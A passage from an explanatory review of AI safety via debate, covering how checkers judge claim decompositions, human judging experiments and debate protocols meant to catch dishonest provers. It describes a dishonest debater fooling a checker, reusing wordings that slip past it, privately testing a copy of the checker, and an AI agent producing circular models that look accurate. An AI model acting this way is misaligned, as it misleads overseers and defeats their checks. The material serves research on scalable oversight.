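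*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of padding can inflate automated scores. A common score is the share of a text's subclaims that evidence supports, so a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get full marks. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored over 80 per cent while conveying almost no information. Jiang and colleagues propose dropping any subclaim that follows from another and giving more weight to informative ones. A checker can drop redundant subclaims in the same way from any decomposition whose result is a count or a sum.

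Researchers have not settled whether subclaims should be atomic, meaning that each contains only one fact. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their criteria because the splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found that the best size depends on the system that checks the subclaims. One earlier method averaged 23 subclaims per input and another fewer than two, while their own averaged eight and was about six points more accurate than either. In a recursive debate, size is no reason to reject a subclaim, because later rounds can split it, and only the subclaims that are not split further have to be small enough for the judge.

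The wording of the checker's question matters as well. Roy Dipta and colleagues first had a model rate how relevant each question was to the claim, and it scored almost all of them at about 0.9 out of 1, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. They got a more useful signal by removing one answer at a time and seeing whether the verdict changed. When they tested the effect of dropping each of their five rewards, dropping the one based on this signal hurt accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of claims the most, lowering it by 4.8 points. A checker could likewise ask, for each subclaim, what would happen to the main claim if that subclaim were false.

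Recent models write better decompositions than older ones, but they still make mistakes. Only 27 per cent of the decompositions that Weir and colleagues collected from the 2023 models passed their rubric. King and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, by having it break down the claim that an AI agent had completed a task. On coding tasks, its decompositions passed between 92 and 99 per cent of the sufficiency tests. They did worse on necessity, passing between 65 and 80 per cent of the tests on business software tasks. These are ranges because the three models acting as judges disagreed. They disagreed even more about a smaller model's decompositions, which passed 42 per cent of the necessity tests according to one judge and 64 per cent according to another.

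A valid decomposition doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that splitting a claim helped only when each subclaim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every subclaim didn't help and often made the results worse. When the verdicts on subclaims were unreliable, abstaining harmed the final answer less than a confident mistake did. This finding offers some support for letting a checker answer "can't tell" and treating that answer as a rejection.

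Almost none of these results involve deception, since the models were trying to split claims well or at least had no reason to split them badly. The work by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to an exception. The criteria show what a checker should look for, but the error rates may be much higher when a debater is looking for splits the checker will wrongly accept.

### What small error rates add up to

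Even a check that rarely accepts invalid decompositions or rejects valid ones can cause problems, because a dishonest debater needs only one invalid decomposition to pass, while an honest debater's decompositions have to pass in every round.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of invalid decompositions, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* invalid decompositions passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 63 per cent for 100 invalid decompositions and 99 per cent for 500. Keeping it below 5 per cent for 100 would require a checker that wrongly accepts only about one in 2,000.

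Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid decompositions. An honest debater gets through ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a rejection means losing, the honest debater loses about four debates in ten even if it makes no mistakes.

Adding checkers changes both figures. The table assumes that each checker has the error rates above and errs independently of the others.

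| Checkers | An invalid decomposition passes in 100 tries | In 500 tries | An honest debater passes ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 99% | 60% |
| Two, and both must accept | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Three, and the majority decides | 3% | 14% | 93% |

Requiring two acceptances blocks almost all invalid decompositions, but it also blocks most honest debaters. A majority vote of three checkers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker, but takes three times as much checking. This improvement depends on the checkers making independent errors. Three people with the same training, or three copies of one model, will tend to miss the same things, and in the worst case they are no better than one checker.

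Successive attempts might not be independent either. The checker may reject a hundred rewordings of the same bad split for the same reason, in which case 63 per cent overstates the chance that at least one gets through. But once a debater finds a wording that fools the checker, it can reuse that wording, and its next attempt then has far more than a 1 per cent chance of success.

If a rejection ends the debate, a dishonest debater gets one try per debate at getting a bad decomposition past the checker, and usually loses. But training consists of many debates, and a trick that works once earns a reward, which makes the debater more likely to repeat it. A debater that can predict the checker's verdicts, or run a copy of the checker, can also discard its bad attempts in private and submit only one that will pass.

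Under the milder rule, a rejected debater may try once more. An honest debater would then fail a round only if the checker wrongly rejected two decompositions in a row, and would get through ten rounds 98 per cent of the time. But a dishonest debater's chance of passing the check in each round would also roughly double, from 1 to 2 per cent.

Honest debaters can also choose decompositions that are easy to verify. An invalid decomposition may have no version that is easy to verify, so a strict checker could still be fair to honest debaters on some subjects. If every valid decomposition of a subject is hard to follow, a strict checker would mostly hurt honest debaters.

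### Who does the checking

A person could check every decomposition. The checks would have the error rates of human judgement, and a debater would have no quick way to test possible decompositions on the checker beforehand. The person could also ask the debater what a term means before deciding. But this would take a lot of human time, because a ten-round debate needs ten verdicts and training needs a great many debates.

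If people check only a sample of one in ten decompositions, with the same 1 per cent false acceptance rate, an invalid decomposition gets through about 90 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop any particular mistake, but it can still discourage cheating if the penalty for getting caught is large enough, and it can show how often another checker is wrong.

The third option is to check every decomposition with a model that predicts people's verdicts. Weir and colleagues did something similar, but their model, which was smaller than GPT-4, learned from GPT-4's verdicts instead of people's. On science questions, it accepted 57 per cent of the valid decompositions, and 68 per cent of those it accepted were valid. GPT-4 was more lenient. It accepted 90 per cent of the valid decompositions, and 55 per cent of those it accepted were valid. If 27 per cent of the decompositions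 were valid, as in the whole dataset, the smaller model accepted about 10 per cent of the invalid ones and GPT-4 about 27 per cent.

Weir and colleagues preferred the stricter model because, in their system, accepting a bad step wastes search effort on a useless path, while discarding a good step does less harm. Strictness does more harm in a debate that ends at the first rejection. A checker that rejects 43 per cent of valid decompositions would let an honest debater through ten rounds less than 1 per cent of the time. Both models date from before 2025. Current ones would probably do better, but would need to improve a great deal to reach the 1 and 5 per cent assumed above.

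A model checker also stays the same while the debater learns. Roy Dipta and colleagues warn that a system trained against a model judge can pick up the judge's blind spots, and a debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to find them. People would need to keep labelling the debater's latest decompositions and retraining the checker on them, since a checker that does well on earlier ones may do badly on new ones.

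Confirming that a checker is good enough takes many labels too. Metropolitansky and Larson compared a model's entailment verdicts with their own on 80 subclaims and found five disagreements. That sample was large enough for their purpose, comparing methods. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a checker accepts fewer than 1 per cent of invalid decompositions would require it to reject about 300 in a row, and showing that it accepts fewer than one in 2,000 would require about 6,000. Those decompositions should come from a debater that is trying to get them past the checker, because clumsy ones are easier to reject.

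People and models can share the work of checking subclaims. In *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a study of how models reason about short texts, a trained model discarded subclaims that didn't follow from the original statement, and a person then reviewed the rest and judged 95.7 per cent of them valid. That figure doesn't account for the valid subclaims that the model discarded, which the person never saw. To find out how common such false rejections are in a debate, people would have to check a sample of the subclaims the model rejected.

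## How well people judge and build decompositions

The value of a human checker depends on how often people accept bad decompositions and reject good ones. Nobody appears to have measured either rate in a recursive debate. In the closest test, people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time and often accepted arguments with a gap in them. Later studies, in which people repaired decompositions or reviewed plans written by language models, offer some evidence about what helps people notice a gap.

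### An experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true, or at least 90 per cent confident that it was false. In both cases the expert then argued that it was true, writing subclaims to support it and finding quotations to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

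The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. A checker in a recursive debate would answer a similar question, although this one covers only whether the subclaims are sufficient. Other judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Both groups also saw the rebuttal quotations.

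At least four judges assessed each step. Ought took the answer at a chosen rank, such as the lowest or the median, and passed the step if that answer exceeded a chosen threshold. If any step failed, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

Each argument came in three versions. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and the claim with quotations and subclaims at depth 2. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements in all.

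The 49 depth-2 arguments had 207 steps in total. Only one step in each argument tested a decomposition. The other 158 steps tested whether quotations supported a subclaim. Ought's accuracy figures combine both kinds of step.

### Judges leaned towards believing

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The median probability they gave was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Any success with the longer versions therefore came from the arguments rather than clues in the claim's wording.

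Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so for each version it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. The totals differ slightly because two of the 51 arguments had too few judgements at depth 2.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
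| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, 91 per cent of the claims the judges accepted were true (precision 0.91). They rejected nearly all the false claims, but accepted only 42 per cent of the true ones (recall 0.42).

Even this result is biased upward, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Ought reported accuracies between 0.55 and 0.67 for three other settings. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

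The experiment suggests that people judge claims better when they see evidence, but the results for depths 1 and 2 are too close to show whether breaking the argument into subclaims also helps. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Depth 2 also had a small advantage, since judges who assessed a main claim could see up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400 at depth 1.

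The best settings at depth 2 passed a step if roughly the lowest probability that any judge gave it was above 23 per cent. Each argument received about 32 judgements, so one judge who strongly doubted one step could cause the whole claim to be rejected.

This worked better than taking a typical judge's answer because typical judges were too trusting. The average probability they gave was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Strong doubts were more informative. In nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, but only one of the 24 for true claims, about a quarter of the judges gave some step a probability below 25 per cent.

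This affects how a debate should combine several checkers' verdicts, since a majority vote fails when most of them believe the same bad step. Ought's results suggest that one strong objection should count for more than several mild approvals, though this rule would also reject many good arguments. But Ought fitted the settings that support the rule afterwards, so it needs a fresh test.

Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck everyone as false. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

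### The missing evidence that judges overlooked

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more ordinary setting, in which a step passed if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. Nine of the false claims (36 per cent) passed, and 12 of the true ones (50 per cent) failed. These error rates are far above the 1 and 5 per cent that make a ten-round debate difficult even with a good checker.

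In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One case concerned a film that China had banned. The claim was that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The expert offered four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
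- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these four subclaims is about whether the politics was the reason for the reviewer's pleasure at the film's spread, although together they seem to support the claim. Three are about politics and the fourth is about the pleasure. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge who assumed that all four subclaims were true should still have doubted the claim, because a person can be glad that a political film is reaching audiences without caring about its politics.

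This is the closest available test of whether people notice a misleading decomposition, and the judges failed it. They only had to see that the fourth subclaim was about the film while the main claim was about its political statement, which required no knowledge of China or cinema. The related subclaims around it probably made the difference harder to see.

The second expert could not point this out either, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a review is unlikely to contain a sentence denying a motive that nobody had suggested. In a debate with freer rules, the honest debater could write that the subclaims give no reason for the reviewer's excitement. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals but had not tried them.

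In another false acceptance, the quotation rule hurt even though the review contained the answer. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations showed the reviewer calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate. A reader of the whole review would have understood this, but the evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters and the rebuttal was limited to 200. The judges misjudged a quotation, so a better check on decompositions would not have helped.

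Eight of the nine false acceptances also involved a step that Ought considered too complex. Factored cognition is supposed to make each step easy, but judges still had to weigh quotations against rebuttals and think about the exact wording of a claim. Splitting the steps further might have helped, but it would also have produced more steps, each with its own chance of a mistake.

People can notice this kind of gap when they have a detailed checklist. Weir and colleagues give an example similar to the one about the banned film. The claim was that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in several mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. One premise was that Vincent had appeared in several mob films, and another was that De Vito had directed several. Nothing connected Vincent's films to De Vito's, and the annotators gave the decomposition 3 out of 5, one point short of a pass.

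Without such a list, the annotators of two earlier datasets accepted most decompositions, including many that Weir and colleagues found redundant, irrelevant or fallacious.

Even with the list, agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had practised together on several examples. Most of their disagreements came from simple oversights, such as forgetting a rubric condition or missing a flaw, and they resolved these by discussion. A lay checker working alone would not have that practice or discussion.

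### True claims that failed

The 12 false rejections in Ought's experiment show how hard it is to build a good decomposition. In eight of them, mistakes by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially. Some experts wrote ambiguous claims or chose quotations that did not clearly support them. Others wrote subclaims that were more specific than necessary. A subclaim that goes beyond what the review supports will fail, and under Ought's rule the main claim then fails too.

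These experts had read the whole review, believed the claim, understood the purpose of the experiment, and could choose claims that suited an argument of this size. Their mistakes still contributed to the failure of eight of the 24 true claims. Human-written decompositions are therefore not necessarily good examples for a debater to learn from, at least without a second person checking them.

Six of the false rejections were harder to avoid because the evidence was indirect. One review describes a woman called Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that belches black smoke in front of her, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole suggests the film is good, but no single sentence is much evidence of its quality, so an argument made of short quotations loses the overall effect. Ought expected larger trees to help,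 since debaters could then argue about such nuances, but it didn't test trees deeper than depth 2.

The true error rates may be somewhat lower than the recorded ones. Ought thought that the truth of the main claim was ambiguous in five of the false rejections, and that three of the falsely accepted claims were not necessarily false.

### How much of this applies to debate

Ought's judges had a harder task than a checker would. An honest debater could explain a gap in its own words instead of looking for a quotation, and a checker could ask the debater a question. Checkers could also practise and get feedback on their mistakes, but Ought's judges had little practice or feedback. Ought took their disagreement as a sign that the task was not clear enough.

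Other features made the judges' task easier. The arguments had about four steps each, the claims stayed close to the text, and nobody had practised misleading the judges. Even without such practice, the expert who wrote the subclaims about the banned film produced a convincing bad decomposition. A debater that had learned from thousands of verdicts would probably produce them much more often.

The subject was also easy. Anyone who reads English can follow a film review, so the judges could in principle have seen that the reviewer's motive was missing. A layperson would be less likely to notice a gap in the argument about the melting ice cube.

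We therefore can't infer much about a real debate from the exact error rates. The tendency to judge what an argument contains and overlook what it lacks is more likely to appear there too, because nothing about film reviews or quotations explains it. OpenAI's judges did the same in the physics debates.

### Repairing decompositions when the answers are known

The next dated entries in Ought's list of its factored cognition work, from September 2022, are a tutorial and a software library for programs made of many language model calls. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) used this library to study how well people can improve a decomposition that a model then carries out.

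They worked as follows.

1. The developers wrote a simple decomposition, such as "find the most relevant paragraph, then answer from it".
2. They ran it on research papers for which they already had the right answers.
3. When an answer was wrong, they looked through a record of every intermediate step to find the one that had failed.
4. They repaired that step, often by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and ran the program again.

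Most of the tasks concerned medical trials. One was to say whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Another was to list a paper's experiments and their arms (the groups that received different treatments) and to describe how well participants kept to their treatment. The last task was to answer questions about papers on language processing. The table gives accuracy on papers the developers had set aside for testing.

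| Task | Number of test items | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the trial arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions on language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

People can clearly repair decompositions under these conditions, but they were much worse at predicting which repairs would help. For the first placebo question, the developers wrote a decomposition that mirrored their own reasoning. One branch consisted of listing the trial's arms, checking whether any looked like a placebo, and checking whether participants could have told which arm they were in. The other consisted of checking whether each paragraph showed that the trial had used a placebo, then combining the answers.

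The records showed that almost all the improvement came from the second branch. Whenever the model identified an arm in the first branch that looked like a placebo, it also concluded that participants might have known which arm they were in, so the branch gave no clear answer. Most people would probably have endorsed the first branch, since it consists of questions a careful reader would ask. It failed because the model could not answer one of them reliably. The developers could see this only because they had the right answers and a full record of the steps.

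The developers also tried a much cruder method, a short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It scored 94 per cent on the same question but described the placebo correctly only 10 per cent of the time. A careful decomposition therefore added little on the easier question but a great deal on describing the placebo.

Other sensible ideas had mixed results. In one, the model reread all the paragraphs it had selected and discarded those it did not need. Adding this step raised accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent on listing experiments, but lowered it from 78 to 70 per cent on trial arms and from 61 to 54 per cent on adherence. Adding background to each paragraph, so that it made sense to the model on its own, also raised accuracy on experiments and lowered it on the other two tasks.

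Reppert and colleagues note that the developer always had access to the correct answer. A checker in a debate does not, and has to judge the decomposition by reading it. The placebo branch results suggest that reading is a poor way to tell whether a model can answer the subclaims. They are weaker evidence that reading is a poor way to judge validity, since the branch may have been valid.

### Reviewing what language models write

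How hard a decomposition is to check depends heavily on what the reviewer has to compare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. They found that the model had misstated the text in one claim and missed three others. In a similar audit in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), reviewers checked 120 questions that a model had broken into parts and accepted 103 (86 per cent) as consistent with the original question and its chain of reasoning.

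Both rates are much higher than the 27 per cent of decompositions that passed Weir and colleagues' rubric. Older models explain part of the difference, but the standards also differed. Reviewers in the first audit had everything they needed in the text, whereas Weir and colleagues had to think of ways the premises could be true and the claim false. All three figures describe the models' work, and they are accurate only if the reviewers were right.

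In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), two people with experience of machine-learning research read descriptions of research ideas, some of which lacked a detail needed to carry out the idea. They scored 91 out of 100 on real cases and 95 on artificial ones when judging whether a description was ready to use, but 52 and 65 when locating the defects. They saw both a flawed and a complete version of each description, which may have made judging readiness easier than it would have been with only one version.

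If this pattern holds for arguments, it helps a checker who only has to accept or reject a decomposition. It is less helpful to an honest debater who has to explain the flaw to a judge or wants to know how to fix a rejected decomposition. But Ought's judges did badly at the easier task, so the result may depend on expertise in the subject.

### Questions that help people notice gaps

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-chosen question makes reviewers more careful. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans were faulty: one contained a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

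After giving a first verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing one of the steps. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions and a fourth answered neither. All four groups then gave a final verdict.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance (people's tendency to accept faulty work from the AI) the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to which question worked better. Asking both had no clear benefit.

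Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that people may do better with a question about assumptions than with one about what would happen if a subclaim were false. The second question still looks promising for a checker in a debate because a similar test worked well on language models. But the question about assumptions would also have suited the argument about the banned film, which assumed that the reviewer was excited about the politics. Each kind of fault appeared in only one task, so the study can't show whether asking about assumptions helps people notice missing steps in particular.

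Breaking material into smaller pieces may also help, though the evidence is thin. In *Evalet* (2025), ten people reviewed a language model's evaluations of some texts. They found an average of 3.4 problems with the evaluations when they saw them in fragments and 2.3 when they saw them whole. They did not find more problems in the texts themselves, averaging 2.7 with fragments and 3.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants attributed this to their trust in the model's evaluations.

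Letting reviewers rewrite a plan has risks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with AI agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants who could edit the agent's plan fixed some weak plans, but in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It did not help them judge when to trust the result, possibly because wrong plans could still be convincing. Letting checkers rewrite decompositions in a debate could cause the same problems, so it may be safer to limit them to accepting, rejecting and asking questions.

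### Expertise helps, but not enough

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a system for predicting which employees would leave a company. They worked with an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they or the agent had to invent a substitute.

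When left to itself, the agent tended to use circular reasoning to predict which employees would leave. For example, it might label employees as leavers because they worked long hours and attended few meetings, then train a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings. The model would score 90 per cent or more, but only because the agent had defined the label using the same two measures. Defining a label, training a model and measuring its accuracy are all reasonable steps, but together they don't show who will leave, just as true subclaims can fail to support a claim.

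Fifteen participants managed to train a model, and 11 of these models were circular in this way. None of the 12 participants with less data science experience noticed the problem in their own model, and only two of the eight experts did. Three of the experts and five of the others could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left. Participants who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

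The participants were trying to finish a task, not check an argument, so a dedicated checker would probably do better. But scrutiny took time. The participants who understood their work best had completed 30 per cent of the task on average, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. If checking decompositions is similar, checkers who are paid per decomposition or have a long queue will tend to approve more bad ones.

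Most participants overlooked the problem with circular models, and the language model that helped score their work sometimes missed it too. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra suggest scores, and two human experts then verified all 160. The experts corrected 15, most of them on the item about circular models.

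## Errors that pass even a correct check

Even a checker who never made a mistake would let some lies through, because a valid decomposition passes whether or not the debater's answers are true. The opponent has to find the false answers, and in what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, it can only guess which they are.

How often an opponent finds a false subclaim by guessing depends on the aggregation rule. If a claim needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, a single false one overturns it, and an opponent who picks at random finds it 1 time in 99. If a claim needs only a majority, and a debater defends a false claim by reporting that 66 subclaims are true, a random pick among those 66 finds a false one at least 26 per cent of the time. Both decompositions are valid, and a checker should accept both.

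Theorists have proposed two debate protocols for this problem. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of looking for the flaw. In a newer protocol from Li and colleagues, a debater loses if a few wrong subclaims could too easily overturn its argument. Both protocols use the same measure of sensitivity.

### How to measure sensitivity

The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, and it comes from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. It can be understood as a game between two debaters. The dishonest debater chooses which of its answers will be false, and it has to choose enough of them to change the outcome, since otherwise its answer to the claim would be correct. The opponent then picks one answer to examine. If both play as well as possible, the opponent finds a false answer with probability 1/*s*, where *s*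 is the sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 4 gives the opponent a one-in-four chance.

For the exact definition, take an aggregation rule and the debater's list of answers. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the result of the rule. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*). The sensitivity *s* is the largest possible sum of these weights under two conditions:

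- No weight is negative.
- For each subclaim, the weights of all the sensitive blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under limits on other sums. Dividing the weights by *s* turns them into probabilities. If the debater picks a block with these probabilities and lies about everything in it, each answer is false with probability at most 1/*s*.

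The opponent's best search is the solution to a second linear program, called the dual. Here each subclaim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*), and the sum of these weights should be as small as possible:

- No weight is negative.
- In every sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims add up to at least 1.

The smallest sum in the dual always equals the largest sum in the original program, so both are *s*. The opponent examines subclaim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/*s*.

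In one of the two cases Li and colleagues work through, the claim is true if a majority of its subclaims are, and the debater says that two thirds of them are true. Reversing the majority requires changing a sixth of all the answers, or a quarter of the "true" ones. The debater hides its lies best by choosing that quarter at random, and the opponent searches best by sampling uniformly from the "true" answers. This gives a sensitivity of 4.

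In the other case, the claim needs all *q* subclaims. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so each can have a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is *q*.

For a majority rule, the sensitivity is the number of "true" answers divided by the number that must be wrong to overturn the result. The table shows this calculation for 99 subclaims.

| The claim needs | The debater says this many are true | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds a lie |
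|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| A majority | 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| A majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority | 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| A majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All of them | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The same rule can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on the answers. When a debater reports a narrow majority, the argument is about as fragile as a long chain of steps.

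The opponent sometimes does better by examining some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a drug works if the trial records are genuine and at least five of nine trials found a benefit, and the debater answers "true" to all ten subclaims. If the claim is false, the debater has lied either about the records or about at least five trials. The dual gives the records a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/5, for a sensitivity of 2.8. The opponent should therefore examine the records about 36 per cent of the time and each trial about 7 per cent of the time, which gives it at least about a 36 per cent chance of finding a lie in either case. If it drew evenly, it would find forged records only 10 per cent of the time.

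Scientists already use a rougher version of this idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers who combine the results of many studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol so that the opponent never has to find the flaw. The prover breaks claims into subclaims and chooses which one to debate next, while its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

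1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can depend on each other, so the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
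4. A trusted random process draws answers to the subclaims using these probabilities, and the aggregation rule turns them into an answer to the claim. If this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, ideally the one whose probability is most wrong.
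6. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

The fourth step tests whether the estimator is consistent. If it first gives a claim a probability of 20 per cent, but its probabilities for the subclaims then imply 90 per cent, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.7 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who finally exposes a bad estimate gains more than it lost earlier.

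Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to someone reviewing code. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If a programmer hands over tangled code whose faults neither of them can find, the reviewer can still say that it probably doesn't work.

The factoring example shows why this helps against obfuscated arguments. Exactly one of the two prime factors of RSA-2048 lies below its square root. A dishonest prover claims that the number has no such factor and divides the range up to the square root into 99 parts. For each part, a subclaim states that it contains no prime factor. A primality test shows that the prover's main claim is false but doesn't locate the factor. The estimator therefore predicts that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 98/99 probability of being true.

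These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the random draw. It then has to pick a range without knowing where the factor is. If it says the estimate for that range is too low, it is right 98 times in 99, when the estimate is off by 1/99, and wrong once in 99, when the estimate is off by 98/99. The gains and losses cancel exactly, as they do if it says "too high", so the prover gains nothing on average by lying, even though the estimator hasn't found the factor.

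### Why honest provers need stable arguments

The same estimates can be used against an honest prover. Suppose another number is prime, and the prover again divides the range into 99 parts, none of which contains a factor. A dishonest estimator says that the number isn't prime and that exactly one part contains a factor. Its estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 1/99. After three rounds of this, the error at the leaf is 1/970,299, too small for the judge's verdict to offset the lie about the whole claim unless the stakes rise as fast as the error shrinks.

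Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's decompositions to be stable. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most *ε*, the probability of the claim may be off by at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fixed in advance. A July 2026 version of their paper corrected an earlier definition of stability and showed that, under the new one, a decomposition is stable for a given *ρ* exactly when its sensitivity, with the correct answers filled in, is at most *ρ*. For "all of 99", errors of 1/99 in each subclaim can add up to a completely wrong answer, so *ρ* would have to be 99.

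Stability protects only the honest prover. Without it, a prover with a true but fragile argument may lose, which makes the debate less useful, but a dishonest prover still can't gain on average against a good estimator.

For example, with *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover who can answer all its subclaims earns an average reward of at least 1/256. A prover who answers only a fraction of questions correctly earns at most that fraction of 1/256 on average, plus a small amount that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. Someone training the prover could therefore compare its average reward with a known threshold, provided the estimator was playing well.

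The guarantee holds only on average over the questions used, so a dishonest prover may still win on particular questions. It also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. For every dishonest prover there is an estimator that gives it no advantage from lying, but an estimator that works against one prover may fail against another. In training, the estimator would have to keep adapting as the prover changes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover.

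The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting probabilities that the prover could tell apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can do this for a hard question. The proof's limit on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, which rules out rounds with 99 subclaims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models in these roles and did not get honest debaters.

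### Making sensitive arguments lose

The protocol from Li and colleagues gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems and doesn't require the opponent to estimate anything. Before the debate, the parties agree on a sensitivity limit *ρ* and a number of rounds *d*.

1. The first debater breaks the claim into subclaims and answers all of them. If its answers don't yield its answer to the claim under the aggregation rule, it loses.
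2. The opponent computes the sensitivity by solving the dual linear program. If the result is above *ρ*, the first debater loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim with the probabilities that the dual provides, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After *d* rounds, the judge decides the leaf, and the first debater wins if its answer there was correct.

Suppose the first debater's answer to the original claim is wrong. Correcting all its false answers to the subclaims would make the aggregation rule give the right answer, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. The dual gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together weigh at most *ρ*. The opponent therefore draws a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The same reasoning applies to the false subclaim in each later round, so after *d* rounds the opponent reaches a false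 leaf with probability at least *ρ*⁻ᵈ.

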